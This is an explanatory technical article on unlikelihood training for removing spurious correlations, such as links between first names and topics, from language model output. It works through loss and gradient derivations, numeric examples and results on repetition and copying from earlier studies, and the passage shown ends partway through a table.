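# Unlikelihood training as a remedy for spurious correlations in language models

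## Spurious correlations and how language models learn them

Language models, the programs that produce text in chatbots and similar systems, are normally trained by raising the probability of the words that occur in example text. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty that lowers the probability of words the developers have marked as undesired. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method to stop models from repeating themselves. *Hi, my name is Martha* (Smith and Williams, 2021) applied it to a chatbot whose topics of conversation varied with the first name its partner gave.

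A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds in the training text although neither the meaning of the text nor the task requires it, for example a link between a name and a topic. Such links are still common. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models fill a blank with one of two first names. Across 300,000 answers, the models more often chose names that were popular, older, white and less stereotypically male. Few experiments have directly tested whether penalizing words can remove links of this kind from a model's output, and much of the work on unlikelihood training concerns other faults.

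### Next-token prediction and likelihood training

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, called the context, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and predicts again.

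The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers inside the model, which training adjusts. At each position in the training text, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that really comes next and computes a loss of −log p. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82 in natural logarithms. If it continues with "that", which the model gave a low probability, the loss is 2.53. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0. The program then shifts the numbers slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this across the whole text. Raising the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.60 would cut its loss to 0.51. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, those of the other three words would then total 0.40 instead of 0.56.

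This procedure is called likelihood training. Developers use the same loss in pretraining, mostly on web text, and in fine-tuning, when they train an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Accidental patterns can enter at either stage. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces odd behaviour in recent models to incidental features of their fine-tuning data. The loss formula includes only the probability of the token that occurred. Raising that probability leaves less for the other tokens, but the loss does not single out any of them as a mistake.

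### Sarah and the sandwiches

Smith and Williams imagine a training corpus in which the name Sarah always occurs in sentences about sandwiches. They call this a contingent fact, since a person's name does not determine what she eats. They point out that large models often cannot distinguish contingent facts from necessary ones, and may treat sandwiches as part of what "Sarah" means.

Likelihood training moves a model towards using a spurious correlation when this lowers the loss. Suppose the corpus holds 100 sentences about what somebody ordered, each ending in "sandwiches" or "soup". Ten are about Sarah, and all ten end in "sandwiches". Of the 90 about other people, nine end in "sandwiches" and 81 in "soup". A model that ignores names minimizes its loss by always giving "sandwiches" a probability of 0.19, for an average loss of 0.49. A model that uses the name can give "sandwiches" a probability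 of 1 after Sarah and 0.10 after anybody else, which lowers the average loss to 0.29. Most of the gain comes from the ten sentences about Sarah, where the loss falls from 1.66 to 0.

The same loss, −log p, also teaches a model things that people want it to know, and it does not distinguish them from spurious correlations. Jurafsky and Martin list sentences from which next-word prediction could teach a model that the square root of 4 is 2, or that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Their list ends with "The professor said that he", from which a model might learn, after enough similar sentences, to associate professors only with men.

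Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, planted a spurious correlation in synthetic data. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on some of these profiles, then fine-tuned them to answer "I don't know" about people who were not in the data. As ρ rose, the models gave that answer less often about people who were not in the data, and recalled fewer facts about those who were. Larger models did no better. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting based on kernel methods, any model that generalises well will rely on such correlations, because it generalises by using regularities in its data and the surname link is one of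 them. Kernel methods are much simpler than language models, so the proof is only suggestive here.

Calling the link between surname and birth city "spurious" is debatable. In a world built with a high ρ, guessing a stranger's birth city from their surname would usually be right, and the model's mistake is stating the guess as a fact.

### Deciding which correlations are spurious

A correlation in generated text is spurious when the output probabilities change with a feature of the context that should not matter. This change can be measured by swapping one name for another, such as Sarah for Emily, while holding the rest of the context fixed, and comparing what the model writes. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant et al., 2022) ran a similar test on news headlines. The model received an article and a tag requesting a short or a long headline, and the tag alone should have decided the length. But in the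 training data, the article also predicted the length. Articles on niche subjects such as "saildrone", a weather service, tended to have short headlines. The model produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when the tag matched the length of the article's real headline, and 64.1% of the time when it requested the opposite.

Deciding which features "should not matter" takes judgment. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of reviewers who like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a favourable review. Changing "pizza" to "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" keeps the review favourable, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not, so by this test only the pizza link is spurious. Applying the test requires knowing what makes a review favourable, and Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlations cannot be meaningfully defined without such knowledge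 of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features that affect the right answer without determining it are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. A model should keep using those features but stop relying on them alone, which is harder to teach than ignoring them.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) took a stricter view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that every simple correlation between a feature and a label is spurious in complex language tasks. Context can always change what a single word implies, as "not" does in "not amazing". In an ideal training set, on this view, no word predicts the answer by itself. Developers can approach this ideal by dataset balancing, which means adding or removing examples until the correlations disappear.

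Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) replied in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing can do both too little and too much. Their toy dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the individual words are balanced. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and misread "not very good". Balancing the pairs too would block this shortcut, but sometimes only the pairs help predict the label. If the right output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, neither input is informative alone, and balancing the combinations removes all the information. The same happens to any collection of texts once the balancing extends to combinations as long as the longest document.

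Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that a fully balanced dataset is desirable. A reader asked "who is the president of the U.S.?" without context assumes the question is about the current president. The answer changes if the context is the year 2019 or the first season of *The West Wing*. This default assumption is a correlation that fails in some contexts, but a model without it would know less about the world. They make an exception for social biases, such as links between professions and gender, where there is good reason to want no default.

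Even with names, people can disagree about which correlations are spurious. Smith and Williams count any measurable difference between groups as bias, but they grant that some people may want a chatbot to react to the identity their name conveys, and ask which reactions are legitimate. For their own work they chose a chatbot that assumes nothing from a name. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the literature, starting with 65 papers, and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. These standards can conflict, since a link between surname and birthplace may hold on new data and still do harm. An experimenter who reports removing a spurious correlation therefore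 needs to say which feature should not matter, and for what task.

### Insults and endless repetition are different faults

Researchers have used unlikelihood training against several faults in language models and often describe those faults in the same terms. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used versions of one loss against copying, repetition, overused words and contradictions, and wrote that it corrects for "known biases". Because the formula is shared, readers may be tempted to treat success against one fault as evidence about the others.

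*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) observes that standard pretraining teaches a model to imitate internet text, including its offensive comments, personal information and faulty code. A model that answers an insult with an insult has learned a real pattern in how people write online, although people do not want it repeated. The meaning of the exchange explains the reply. The natural measure of this fault is how often the model produces the unwanted text.

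Endless repetition is a generation failure in which the model departs from human text. Welleck and colleagues had a model continue passages by always choosing the most probable token. In its continuations, 43% of the n-grams (short runs of tokens) were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

A model that has learned a spurious correlation reproduces its data accurately, and its output may be fluent and polite. A single reply about sandwiches to someone called Sarah looks normal, and the fault shows only when somebody compares it with the replies other people get. Spurious correlations can overlap with other faults, since a chatbot might insult people with certain names more than others. But a fall in repetition, or in the total number of insults, is not evidence that a penalty has removed a link between a name and a topic.

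### Four questions to ask of an experiment

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk and Alarcón, 2026) argues that studies of how models treat different users are hard to compare because their cues, outcomes and checks vary so much. Experiments with unlikelihood training vary even more, because many were not designed to study spurious correlations. Four questions help to classify each experiment.

A study needs to measure a spurious correlation as a difference between contexts, because a penalty can make a behavior rarer without weakening the correlation. Suppose a chatbot mentions sandwiches in 40% of its replies to Sarah and 10% of its replies to other people, and a penalty reduces these figures to 20% and 5%. Sarah is still four times as likely to hear about sandwiches. If the penalty reduced only her figure to zero, it would create a new correlation in the opposite direction. *First-Person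 Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes a way to measure the difference by sending the same prompt under different user names. Since a chatbot's replies vary even under the same name, the comparison has to cover many replies to each. The approach comes from social science. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious job applications and received 50% more callbacks for names like Emily and Greg than for names like Lakisha and Jamal.

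Fine-tuning changes a model with or without a penalty. When Smith and Williams fine-tuned their chatbot on its own conversations without penalising anything, its measured gender bias fell somewhat. Measuring the effect of a penalty therefore requires comparing the penalised model with a control model that receives the same further training without the penalty.

If a model succeeds on the names or sentences used in unlikelihood training, it could mean that the spurious link is gone, or that the model has learned a list of exceptions. For example, a model may stop producing "sandwiches" after "Sarah" but still produce it after "Sara", just as a model can memorise "very good" without learning what "very" does. Testing contexts that the penalty did not cover helps distinguish between these explanations.

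An evaluation of the penalty should also check output quality, because a chatbot that gave everybody the same reply would show no name bias. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes two kinds of test that are useful together: invariance tests, which change something irrelevant and check that the output stays the same, and sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that ought to alter the answer. Many researchers also report perplexity, which is derived from the average loss on text outside the training set, where lower is better. Perplexity can miss damage to generated text. Welleck and colleagues point out that the standard loss puts little emphasis on the top of the ranked list of tokens, and a model that always picks the most probable token uses only the top of that list. Human ratings of the text are therefore a useful second check.

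## The unlikelihood objective and what it does to probabilities

Unlikelihood training adds a term to the likelihood loss for each negative candidate, a token that the developers have marked as undesired at that step. If the model gives a candidate probability p, its unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p). The loss is 0 when p is 0, about 0.05 when p is 0.05, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.99, so lowering the loss means lowering p.

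Welleck and colleagues sum this loss over all the candidates at a step, multiply the sum by a penalty weight α and add the usual likelihood loss:

loss = −log p(next token) − α × [sum over candidates c of log(1 − p(c))]

Suppose the training text is "Sarah ordered soup" and "sandwiches" is the only negative candidate for the last word. If the model gives "soup" a probability of 0.3 and "sandwiches" 0.6, the likelihood loss is 1.20 and the unlikelihood loss is 0.92. The total is 2.12 with α = 1, and just the likelihood loss with α = 0.

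Researchers must choose which tokens to penalise, since the formula does not specify them. To stop repetition, Welleck and colleagues penalised every token that had already appeared in the context, except the true next token. This exception prevents the likelihood and unlikelihood terms from pushing the same token's probability in opposite directions. A program can collect the penalised tokens without human labelling, but the penalty also makes common words less likely, since they appear in almost every context.

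Applying unlikelihood training to spurious correlations takes more work, because someone has to specify both the words to penalize and the contexts in which to penalize them. Penalizing a word like "shopping" after every name can leave the gap in its probability between names, so either the list of candidates or the weight of the penalty has to depend on the name.

### Penalising text that the model has written

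Token-level unlikelihood applies the penalty only in contexts that appear in the training text. When a model generates text, the context soon consists largely of its own output. Human text rarely repeats the same phrase three times in quick succession, so training on it does little to teach a model to stop after such a repetition. Similarly, a chatbot's own earlier question about somebody's weekend might lead it to bring up shopping in a context that no penalty on human conversations covered.

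Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version. The model reads the first 50 tokens of a passage and writes the next 100, always choosing the most probable token. A program then marks each token in the continuation that belongs to a repeated run of tokens. Each marked token becomes the only candidate at its step, and the loss is −log(1 − p) as before. This version penalises tokens that the model actually wrote, rather than tokens it might have written, as the token-level version does.

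About half of the updates used this penalty and the rest used the loss from the model's original training, which kept the model close to human text. Generating text makes each update slower, but 1,500 updates cut repetition sharply, compared with up to 150,000 updates for the original training. The same procedure could target a spurious correlation if a program marked topic words based on the name in the context.

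### How the penalty changes the scores

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function p_i = exp(z_i) / sum_j exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all tokens. Raising one logit raises that token's probability and lowers the probability of every other token.

The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each logit. It follows from two facts:

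- The derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to p is 1/(1 − p).
- The probability p changes at the rate p(1 − p) with its own logit, and at the rate −p × p_j with the logit of another token j.

Multiplying the two gives

- gradient on the penalised token's logit: p
- gradient on any other token's logit: −p_j × p/(1 − p)

Training moves each logit against its gradient. The penalised token's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own token's current probability. The other tokens' probabilities sum to 1 − p, so the gradients on their logits sum to −p, and the absolute values of all the gradients sum to 2p. The penalty is therefore weaker on less probable tokens. The total is 1 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 0.02 for one with a probability of 0.01.

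Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, proves the same result for a group of tokens penalised together, with their total probability m in place of p. Zhang also fine-tuned a small model to translate sentences into formal representations of their meaning, while a program marked next tokens that would make the representation invalid. With 600 training examples, likelihood training alone cut the probability on such tokens from about 14% to below 2% within the first sixth of training, so the penalty soon had little left to remove. After a tenth of training, models trained with the penalty scored between 3.6 and 11.0 points higher than those trained without it, depending on the amount of data. By the end, the average gain over five runs with 600 examples was 0.74 points, and single runs ranged from a loss of 4.15 to a gain of 5.01.

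An invalid token is never the right answer in Zhang's data, so likelihood training drives its probability towards zero even without the penalty. A spurious correlation, however, is present in the training data. In the imagined corpus, "sandwiches" does follow "Sarah", so likelihood training keeps the probability of "sandwiches" high, and the penalty has to work against the likelihood loss throughout training.

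When some other token comes next, likelihood training lowers the penalised token's logit by p, and the penalty increases this to (1 + α)p. Likelihood training also lowers the logits of the other wrong tokens, but the penalty raises them. Welleck and colleagues show that with α = 1 these two effects cancel when p is 0.5. When p is higher, the update raises the logits of all the other wrong tokens, along with that of the correct token.

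### Negative likelihood has no stopping point

An older penalty, negative likelihood, minimises log p for the undesired token. Its gradient is 1 − p on that token's logit and −p_j on each of the others, so the absolute values sum to 2(1 − p). Multiplying these gradients by p/(1 − p) gives the unlikelihood gradients. The two penalties therefore push the logits in the same direction and differ only in strength, which is equal at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, the absolute gradients sum to 1.98 for negative likelihood and 0.02 for unlikelihood.

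Negative likelihood thus pushes hardest on tokens that the model has almost stopped producing. Its loss also falls without limit as p approaches 0, so training never reaches a minimum. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), a study of methods for making models forget chosen information, reports that when nothing balanced this loss, the model's loss on text it was supposed to remember rose sharply within tens of steps. Its general usefulness score fell to zero, and it ended up producing noise.

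The unlikelihood loss has a minimum of 0, and its gradient shrinks as the penalized word's probability p falls. This makes it gentler on a word like "shopping", which the model should associate less with women's names but still be able to use.

### Does the gradient explode?

The unlikelihood loss grows without limit as p approaches 1, and *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that training with it becomes unstable there. Mu, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to which the models had assigned low probability, and applied the unlikelihood loss to incorrect solutions to which the models had assigned high probability. The gradient on the other tokens contains the factor p/(1 − p), which is 99 at p = 0.99 and approaches infinity as p approaches 1. They argue that with α = 1, such gradients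 would overwrite what the model had learned.

The gradient on the logits stays bounded even though the factor p/(1 − p) approaches infinity as p approaches 1. The factor multiplies p_j, which is at most 1 − p because the probabilities of all tokens sum to 1. At p = 0.99, the factor is 99 and p_j is at most 0.01, so their product is at most 0.99. No logit's gradient exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the absolute values never sum to more than 2. Ordinary likelihood training has the same limits, although its loss also diverges as the probability of the true next token approaches 0.

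A small penalty weight may still have been sensible in this setting, because unlikelihood gradients are much larger than likelihood gradients on probable tokens. The absolute values of the unlikelihood gradients sum to 1.9 on an incorrect token with a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.1 for the likelihood gradients on an equally probable correct token. Mu and colleagues penalised every token of solutions they had selected for being probable, so with equal weights the penalty could easily have dominated training.

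They chose a weight of 0.0001, though the scores they report for other weights do not establish that it is the best choice. Accuracy on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 35.4% at 0.0001, 26.7% at 0.0003 and 30.2% at 0.0005. At the chosen weight, the penalty made little difference to the smallest model they tested in detail, which averaged 25.6% on six benchmarks with the penalty and 26.2% without it.

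*Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also warns of exploding gradients, although its appendix derives a bounded gradient. The hazard is real, but it concerns which tokens receive the largest updates. The gradient is largest on tokens the model is almost certain of, and in ordinary prose these are mostly commas, spaces, prepositions and parts of fixed phrases. Pei and colleagues wanted to move a model away from careless reasoning, examples of which they obtained by prompting the same model to reason badly. A penalty on every probable token of a careless solution would act most strongly on the commas, which careful solutions also contain, and could damage the model's grammar while barely changing its reasoning.

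Their remedy has three parts. The first is a gate that compares a token's probability under the careless prompt and the normal prompt. If the careless prompt makes the token more likely, the gate scales the penalty by the increase; otherwise the penalty is zero. The second part replaces −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), which stays between 0.5 and 1. Its gradient on the token's logit is p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², times the gate. Without the gate, this gradient peaks at 0.125 when p is two thirds and falls to about 0.01 when p is 0.99, where the original loss gives 0.99. The third part is a small extra loss for drifting from the original model.

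Without the third part, a 4-billion-parameter model's distance from the original swung sharply in a test, and the gate stopped working properly around step 120. With all three parts, average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points for models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The gate still gave style tokens, on average, between 2.6 and 3.5 times as much weight as tokens that mattered to the task, compared with 5.4 times for an established method without a gate.

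In these experiments, Pei and colleagues studied errors in reasoning and did not measure a spurious correlation. But their gate resembles a test for one, since it depends on how a token's probability changes when one part of the context changes. Comparing a token's probability after a woman's name and after a man's name could pick out candidates in the same way. The bounded loss would suit this purpose less well, because it would lower the probability of a stereotype that the model produced with 99% confidence almost as little as it lowers the probability of a comma.

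Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Pivot-SD*, trained a model that fills in the words of a reply in a flexible order. They kept the original loss but applied it only to the ten tokens in each incorrect solution that had most reduced the model's uncertainty about the rest. They also kept p slightly below 1 in the calculation, because rounding p up to 1 would mean taking the logarithm of zero. If such a limit is a hard cut-off, the gradient beyond it is zero, so the penalty stops acting on the tokens the model is most certain about.

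Developers can avoid the problem with commas by penalising a hand-written list of topic words, since they choose every word on it. The problem returns if they penalise whole replies for sounding stereotyped.

### "Shopping" falls and "fashion" rises

Lowering one word's probability raises the probability of others, and the penalty does not ensure that those other words are harmless. Suppose a chatbot is about to suggest a hobby after a woman's name, and it gives "shopping" a probability of 0.50, "fashion" 0.30, "chess" 0.15 and "poker" 0.05. The developers penalise only "shopping".

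Since p/(1 − p) is 1 here, the gradient is 0.50 on "shopping", −0.30 on "fashion", −0.15 on "chess" and −0.05 on "poker". A step of size 1 subtracts these numbers from the logits, which multiplies each probability by exp(−gradient) before normalization. This gives 0.50 × exp(−0.50) = 0.303 for "shopping" and 0.30 × exp(0.30) = 0.405 for "fashion". Dividing the four results by their total, 0.935, gives the new probabilities, which are in the table below next to two other ways of applying the penalty.

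| One step of size 1 | shopping | fashion | chess | poker | shopping + fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.800 |
| Penalise "shopping" | 0.324 | 0.433 | 0.186 | 0.056 | 0.757 |
| Penalise both, adding two losses | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.203 | 0.059 | 0.738 |
| Penalise both, using their total | 0.353 | 0.258 | 0.318 | 0.071 | 0.611 |

The probability of "shopping" falls by 0.176, but 0.133 of that goes to "fashion", so the chance of a stereotyped suggestion drops only from 0.80 to 0.757. A test that counted only "shopping" would show a much larger improvement. A second step would raise "fashion" to 0.518, above the starting probability of "shopping".

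"Fashion" was twice as probable as "chess" before the step and is 2.3 times as probable afterwards, so it gains more than a proportional share. Researchers have found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, which also lowers the probability of unsuccessful tokens. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the most probable alternative receives the largest increase in its logit, and *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the effect "Rich-get-Richer". If a model has learned a whole family of stereotyped words, the most probable alternative is likely to be another of them.

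Adding "fashion" to the list does not automatically solve the problem. Welleck and colleagues' formula gives each candidate its own loss, which also raises the logits of the other candidates. In the example, the loss for "shopping" raises the logit of "fashion" by 0.30, and the loss for "fashion" lowers it by the same amount. The probability of "fashion" still rises to 0.328 because the logit of "shopping" has fallen. Zhang's loss, −log(1 − m), where m is the total probability of all the candidates, lowers both logits at once. The chance of a stereotyped suggestion falls to 0.611, and "chess" receives most of the difference.

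Likelihood training can also guide the redistribution, because the training text provides what the penalty lacks, a word the model should write instead. If the next word in the text is "chess", and the program takes one step on the combined loss with α = 1 and "shopping" as the only candidate, the probability of "chess" rises to 0.433, "shopping" falls to 0.195, and "fashion" rises slightly to 0.319.

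*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) shows that penalising the most probable token raises the probability of every other token, while penalising a less probable one can raise some and lower others. According to *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026), when the training step is small, another token becomes more probable only if its probability plus that of the penalised token exceeds a threshold. For the penalties discussed here, the threshold is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities, which is 0.365 in the example.

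If the developers penalised "poker" instead, "shopping" would gain because the sum of the two words' probabilities (0.50 + 0.05) exceeds the threshold, while "fashion" would lose slightly because its sum with "poker" (0.30 + 0.05) falls short. *SPS* (2026) describes how penalising tokens that are already rare concentrates probability on the top token in this way. The effect is small with unlikelihood, where one step against "poker" raises "shopping" from 0.500 to 0.505, but a step of negative likelihood would raise it to 0.579. A developer who used negative likelihood to discourage a rare offensive word could also strengthen the most common stereotype.

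### From one step to a whole training run

The example changes the logits directly, in a single context. Real training changes the model's weights, which affect its output in every context. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the effect of a penalty in one context can spread to others. This could be useful if penalizing "shopping" after "Martha" also made it less likely after "Maria", but less useful if it also became less likely after "Michael".

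In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) accept that a single penalty shifts probability towards the most probable alternatives, but question whether this shift sets the direction of a whole training run. They took a fully trained model's answers as the end point and measured, at earlier stages of its training, whether each part of the loss moved the model towards or away from those answers.

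When training consisted only of a penalty, the penalty moved the model steadily towards its final answers. Its effect was different when the loss also rewarded good answers. In training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the reward for preferred answers accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers on familiar kinds of prompt. On prompts from a different source, the penalty at first moved the model away from the final answers and later towards them. In reinforcement learning, it moved the model away from them throughout. Removing the penalty from the early stage of training on pairs made the model worse, even though the penalty was moving it away from the final answers at that stage.

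These experiments used weighted forms of negative likelihood and related reinforcement learning losses, so the findings may not carry over in detail to −log(1 − p). They still mean that the jump in "fashion" is a risk to check for in the trained model rather than a prediction of how the model will end up.

### The weight that equalises two groups

When likelihood training continues on the same contexts as the penalty, we can calculate where the two balance. Let q be the fraction of times the penalised word actually follows a given context, and assume the model can freely adjust its probabilities in that context.

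Averaged over the data, likelihood training puts a gradient of p − q on the word's logit. This is zero when the model's probability matches the data. A penalty applied at every step adds αp. Training settles where the two sum to zero:

p − q + αp = 0, so p* = q/(1 + α)

The other words share the freed probability in the same proportions as in the data. If the probabilities in the hobby example matched the frequencies in the training text, a penalty on "shopping" with α = 1 would leave "shopping" at 0.25, "fashion" at 0.45, "chess" at 0.225 and "poker" at 0.075. "Fashion" would still gain the most, but no longer more than its proportional share.

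Now suppose that "shopping" has a frequency of 0.2 after women's names and 0.1 after men's. If the developers penalise the word only after women's names, α = 1 lowers its frequency there to 0.1, and the two groups match. With α = 3 it falls to 0.05, and the model links shopping with men instead. Penalising the word after all names divides both frequencies by the same number, so no value of α can change their ratio.

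The weight that equalises the groups differs from word to word and equals the ratio of the two frequencies, minus 1. A word with frequencies of 0.12 and 0.10 needs a weight of 0.2. Applying α = 1 to that word would lower its frequency after women's names to 0.06, which reverses the difference and makes it larger. A single weight for a long list of words will therefore tend to undercorrect the strongest links and reverse the weakest. Developers could calculate a separate weight for each word, but they would still have to measure the result, because the formula covers only one penalised word per context and ignores variation between contexts.

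The balance point also depends on when the penalty applies. The table compares four versions for a word with a frequency of 0.2.

| Penalty | Condition for balance | Result with α = 1 | Weight needed to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood at every step | p − q + αp = 0 | 0.100 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood, true next token exempt | p − q + α(1 − q)p = 0 | 0.111 | 1.25 |
| Unlikelihood, only when the model writes the word | p − q + αp² = 0 | 0.171 | 10 |
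| Negative likelihood at every step | p − q + α(1 − p) = 0 | no balance | 0.11 |

Negative likelihood leaves little room for error in choosing the weight. A weight of 0.11 equalises the two groups, a weight of 0.2 drives the word's probability to zero, and with any larger weight the loss has no minimum. By contrast, doubling the unlikelihood loss's ideal weight from 1 to 2 would only lower the probability from 0.1 to 0.067.

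The third row represents a simplified version of sequence-level training. It assumes that the language model samples words according to their probabilities, in the same contexts as the training text, with one generated step for every step of likelihood training. The penalty then applies only when the word is sampled, a fraction p of the time, so it weakens quickly as the word becomes rarer.

Welleck and colleagues exempted the true next token from the penalty. The exemption barely matters for a word with a frequency of 0.2, but it matters a great deal for strong correlations. Solving the condition in the second row gives p* = q/(1 + α(1 − q)), which divides the odds of the word by 1 + α. With α = 1 and a frequency of 0.9, the word ends at a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.45 without the exemption.

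In the extreme case, where every sentence about Sarah in the imagined corpus ends in "sandwiches", the exemption disables the penalty altogether because "sandwiches" is always the true next token. Removing the exemption would lower its probability to 0.5 with α = 1. But the corpus contains no sentence in which Sarah orders anything else, so there is no evidence for which words should receive the other half.

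## Repetition, copying and contradiction in generated text

Welleck and colleagues designed unlikelihood training to stop language models from repeating themselves, and many later tests of the method also measured repetition. These experiments are good evidence that the method can change what a model writes, but weaker evidence about its effect on spurious correlations, because the researchers did not compare outputs across contexts that differed only in an irrelevant feature such as a name.

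### Repetition in Wikipedia text

In the original experiment, Welleck and colleagues trained two versions of a 16-layer Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They trained one version with likelihood alone and the other with an added token-level penalty on words from earlier in the context. They then fine-tuned copies of both models for 1,500 updates with the sequence-level procedure.

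The table shows the percentage of four-word sequences that were repeats in each model's 100-word continuations of Wikipedia articles. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next word, while beam search keeps several partial continuations and returns the most probable one overall. The rate in human text was 0.6%.

| Training | Repeats, greedy decoding | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
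| Likelihood only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

The sequence-level penalty accounted for most of the reduction in repetition, and on its own it did not raise perplexity. The penalties also led the model to use a wider range of words. With greedy decoding, its continuations contained 10,800 different words after likelihood training and 15,400 after training with both penalties, compared with 19,800 in human text.

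In a further experiment, GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had a repetition rate of 50.6% with greedy decoding. Further likelihood training on Wikitext-103, which served as the control, lowered this only to 46.0%, while fine-tuning with the sequence-level penalty lowered it to 4.2%. The penalty therefore explains nearly all of the improvement. However, perplexity fell from 20.75 to only 18.49 in the penalised model, compared with 15.82 in the control, so the penalised model lost over half the benefit of training on the new text.

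The penalised GPT-2 was no less repetitive than the control model when it predicted the next word of human text. Its top prediction was a word from the recent context 61.3% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the control. The penalty did change how the model continued its own text. A penalty on stereotyped topics in generated chats might be limited in the same way, so a test should include conversations that people wrote.

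Penalising random words also reduced repetition, by over half as much as penalising actual repeats. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the words the model generated, repetition on their validation text fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they penalised actual repeats. This is possibly because a randomly chosen word in such repetitive text is often a repeat. When they penalised 90% of the words, greedy decoding was as repetitive as before. An experiment on names and topics could also penalise random words in one model to test whether the choice of topic words makes a difference.

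The team also asked crowdworkers which of two continuations was more natural. The crowdworkers chose the model with both penalties over the likelihood-only model in 41 of 50 comparisons. The likelihood-only model did better with other decoding methods. Nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the most probable words, reduced its repetition rate to 1.5% without new training. Crowdworkers preferred the penalised model to the likelihood-only model with nucleus sampling 59% of the time, and to a version that blocked repeated four-word sequences 60% of the time, but neither result was statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the penalised model 83% and 74% of the time, respectively. Crowdworkers still preferred the human text to the penalised model's text 64% of the time.

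### Copying and overused words in dialogue

Li and colleagues extended unlikelihood training to dialogue. They started with a model trained on about 2.2 billion examples from Reddit and fine-tuned it on several datasets, with and without penalties. To reduce copying, they penalised words in the model's replies that belonged to a phrase already in the context. To reduce repetition, they did the same for phrases already in the reply.

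On ConvAI2, a set of casual conversations, using both penalties reduced copying from 11.3% to 3.5% of phrases and repetition from 2.1% to 0.2%, with almost no change in perplexity. The largest improvement in repetition was on ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, where the repetition penalty alone cut the rate from 61.7% to 5.5%. Human judges also preferred these answers to the control model's.

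The results were more mixed on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the model receives encyclopedia text to use in its replies. Some copying is appropriate there, and people copied 16.0% of their phrases. The control model copied 44.1%. Penalising copying reduced its rate to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. With both penalties, repetition fell to 0.9%, but copying fell only to 31.3%. Suppressing one fault can evidently make another worse, and measuring only copying would not have shown this.

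Li and colleagues also tried to correct the model's overuse of common words. They compared how often the model and people used each word, and penalised words more heavily the more the model overused them. They then sorted the vocabulary into four groups, which make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of human usage.

| Penalty weight α | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Rarest | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
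| Likelihood only | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 11.4 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 32.8% | 15.4% | 5.8% | 11.9 |
| 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 14.4 |

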